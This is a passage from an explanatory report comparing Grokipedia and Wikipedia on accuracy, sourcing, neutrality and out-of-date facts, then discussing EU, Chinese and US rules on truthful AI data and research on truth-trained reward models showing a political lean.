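| Grokipedia, against Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Grokipedia, against other sites | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, against other sites | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |

Grokipedia's articles were on average 3.7 times as long as GPT-5-mini's. If both sets contain the same number of claims per word and the sampled claims are typical, a Grokipedia article has about three times as many claims that Wikipedia supports as a GPT-5-mini article, and about eight times as many that Wikipedia refutes.

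The first row does not show whether Grok improved on Wikipedia, because it uses Wikipedia as the standard of truth. Grok's corrections of Wikipedia errors count as refuted, and true facts that Wikipedia lacks count as "neither", along with anything Grok invented. The comparison with other sites reduces this problem, and the refuted share there is almost the same. The automatic judge also makes mistakes. In a sample of 99 claims checked against Wikipedia, it classed 33 as refuted, while a human annotator classed 24 as refuted.

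Errors may be more common on less famous subjects. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, which is labeled "fact-checked by Grok". If the article makes one claim per 20 tokens, it contains about 370 claims, and roughly 9% of them are wrong. He thinks Grok invented only seven of the 32 from nothing. A second article merges him with a baseball player of the same name, describing a man who retired from coaching, became a journalist and won a Pulitzer Prize. Many of its statements are true of one man or the other, so a checker that looked for each statement separately in reliable sources might approve them.

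Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him, but it gives too much space to trivial events and too little to important ones, and it omits all criticism of his work. Grokipedia's longer article covers more but is less accurate, and Adair found it almost unreadable, partly because it explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. He thinks Grokipedia shows that AI is good at finding details in obscure online sources, and that Wikipedia's editors could use AI for that.

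### Sources and neutrality

Several groups have studied what Grokipedia cites, which is easier to measure than whether it is right. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that sources which Wikipedia's editors class as "generally unreliable" made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Sources on Wikipedia's blacklist appeared in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles and 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Musk would presumably reject those classifications, since he considers Wikipedia biased. But ratings that combine outside experts' judgements gave a similar result, with 21.3% of Grokipedia's citations going to higher-quality sites, compared with 27.4% of Wikipedia's. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a branch of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, but did this study independently.)

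The studies differ on whether Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does. At launch, 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with only two of Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified nearly 600,000 individual citations from articles collected in September 2026. In a version of their paper revised that October, they found that Grokipedia relies proportionally less than Wikipedia on academic work and journalism, and more on user-generated content and publications by campaign groups and think tanks. The results may differ because Grokipedia changed during the year, because the studies used different articles, or because one counted individual citations and the other looked only at the most-cited websites.

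Musk also intended Grokipedia to correct what he sees as Wikipedia's left-wing bias. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) describes a comparison of nearly 18,000 pairs of articles. Overall, the two encyclopedias cited news sources with a similar political leaning, but Grokipedia's sources leaned further right in articles on religion, history, and literature and art.

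In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) used four language models to rate the neutrality of articles about 1,394 politicians. 39% of the ratings of Grokipedia indicated bias, compared with 29.7% for Wikipedia. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians on the economic right, while Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

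The models differed far more on how much bias there was. DeepSeek's model classified 86.9% of the articles as neutral and Anthropic's Claude only 25%, although both were given the same articles and definition of neutrality. A developer who deleted every article that a model labeled biased would keep most of this collection or lose most of it, depending on the model.

### Facts that go out of date

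A statement that was true when someone checked it can later become false. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no sign that any article had changed between 24 April 2026 and their report in August. Before the halt, Grok had usually decided on readers' suggested corrections within minutes. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Several of them pointed out that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had first sold shares to the public in June, which made any sentence describing it as privately owned false.

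CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok had resumed rechecking some Grokipedia articles and processing suggestions. In November, Adair still found many articles out of date. Grokipedia has grown to more than six million articles. DiResta and Robertson mention a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and similar services, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia. An error in Grokipedia can therefore reach people who never visit it, and might enter the training data of later models.

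People keep using a model after the date its training data ends, so statements that were true when verified can become false. Deleting statements as they expire would also remove the historical record. Adding a date works better, because "In April 2026, SpaceX was privately owned" stays true. The model still needs a search engine for recent events.

### What the laws require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires data sets to be relevant, representative enough and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", all in view of the system's purpose. The Commission's summary above the text omits that qualifier, but the summary has no legal force.

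A single sentence of the law thus requires both accuracy and coverage, which can conflict. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a rare disease, and the diagnosis is doubtful for 40% of those 200 and 5% of the rest. Deleting every doubtful record would remove 80 patients with the rare disease and 490 others, cutting the disease's share of the data from 2% to 1.3%. The remaining records would contain fewer errors but be less representative. Checking the doubtful diagnoses with new tests would meet both requirements but cost more.

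The law leaves developers some room to resolve such conflicts. They can meet the requirements with a combination of data sets, so a small, carefully checked set need not cover everything alone. They must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and decide how to address them. Another provision requires appropriate practices for formulating assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This matters for web text, which can accurately reflect people's belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, even though the belief is false.

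No developer has to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The delay was partly to give standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that should turn the legal requirements into working procedures. The Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, in a separate chapter.

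China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply more directly to chatbots. They require providers to take effective steps to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Here too, one provision combines accuracy with a form of coverage. The April 2023 draft would have made providers guarantee these qualities, but the final version requires only improvement, a concession similar to the EU's "best extent possible". The measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values", which gives providers a legal reason to remove true statements that conflict with official doctrine.

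The US executive order of July 2025 on models bought by the federal government regulates the models' answers instead of their training data. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and a second principle requires ideological neutrality. A company could work towards the first by rewarding a model for declining to answer when it is unsure, without changing the pretraining corpus. A buyer can also test answers much more easily than trillions of tokens of training text. But the order relies on truth and neutrality being compatible, and there is some evidence that training for one does not produce the other.

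### True data and political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give high-scoring ones. They first tested three reward models that other groups had trained on human preferences, and all three gave higher scores to left-leaning statements. The human raters' politics could explain that, so the researchers trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones.

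They used four sets of training data: TruthfulQA, a collection of claims based on Wikipedia, a set of school science questions, and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by language models. They trained Pythia models of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on each set, and had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap usually grew with model size.

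One possible explanation for the lean is that the training data contained political claims. The researchers found such claims in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sets, and removed them before training, so they can explain little of the result. Another possible explanation is style. If words such as "not" were more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a model could learn to give both lower scores. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean on the 4,000 machine-written statements, but its results had no clear relation to the larger models' results on the other three sets.

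Fulay and colleagues leave the cause of the left lean open. They suggest that the models may have learned political associations in pretraining, which truthful fine-tuning data could not be expected to remove. The test statements came from GPT-3.5, which might have written one side more persuasively. Some left-leaning statements may also have had better evidence behind them, for example on climate change. But the lean was strongest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and it reversed on taxation and the death penalty.

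The models are small and old, and the researchers tested only their scores, not the answers of a finished chatbot. Even so, the experiment suggests that training on verified data does not guarantee neutrality. A company selling to the US government would have to test for political lean separately. A political lean in a model also does not prove that its training data was false.

### Who decides what is true

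In 2021 Evans and colleagues proposed institutions that would judge disputed statements by AI systems and certify systems as truthful. They also warned that political interests could capture the institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda. Even an honest institution would make errors, and its rulings might become an official version of the truth that later evidence could not change. They therefore recommended that AI systems remain free to propose unconventional theories, that judges not be tied too closely to earlier rulings, and that the rules target only egregious falsehoods.

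These precautions suit answers better than training data, because people can challenge a false answer they receive, but nobody outside the company can see which pages it deleted from a corpus. Interfering with a model can also take little effort. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* describes how an xAI employee changed Grok's standing instructions in February 2025 so that it would ignore any source that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI acknowledged the change but said it had not authorised it.

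The usual reply is that every corpus already reflects somebody's choices, so leaving it alone is not neutral either. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes an imaginary chatbot in 1543, trained on vast amounts of church text. When asked whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun, it honestly answers no. Saeedeh Mohammadi, who led the study at Trinity College Dublin, similarly says of Grokipedia that AI generation "changes how and where bias enters the system" but does not remove it.

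The reply is correct, but some choices are still safer than others. A truth filter run by the authorities of 1543 would have deleted Copernicus's book, and with it the chatbot's best chance of reaching a different answer. An unfiltered corpus would at least have contained both accounts. A choice is also safer when outsiders can inspect and contest it. Wikipedia publishes every edit and the arguments behind many of them. Grokipedia publishes a log of suggested edits, but DiResta and Robertson found that after a mass rewrite in March 2026, many suggestions once listed as accepted appeared as rejected, sometimes even when the article still contained the change. A developer who selects data for truth could reduce the danger by publishing the selection rules and keeping the deleted text for others to examine.

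Where experts disagree, there may be no settled answer for a filter to apply. Deleting both sides loses coverage, and keeping only one presents the editor's opinion as fact. An editor can often avoid the choice by attributing each view, since "Some economists expect the tax to reduce employment" can be true even if the economists are wrong. Vlahos and colleagues' definition of neutrality, which they based on Wikipedia's policy, follows this approach by requiring articles to present significant viewpoints in proportion and not to state seriously contested claims as facts. Someone still has to decide which viewpoints are significant and which claims are seriously contested. A model also might not retain the attributions, though Mayne and colleagues' results with denials suggest that it is more likely to retain an attribution inside the sentence than one in a label above the page.
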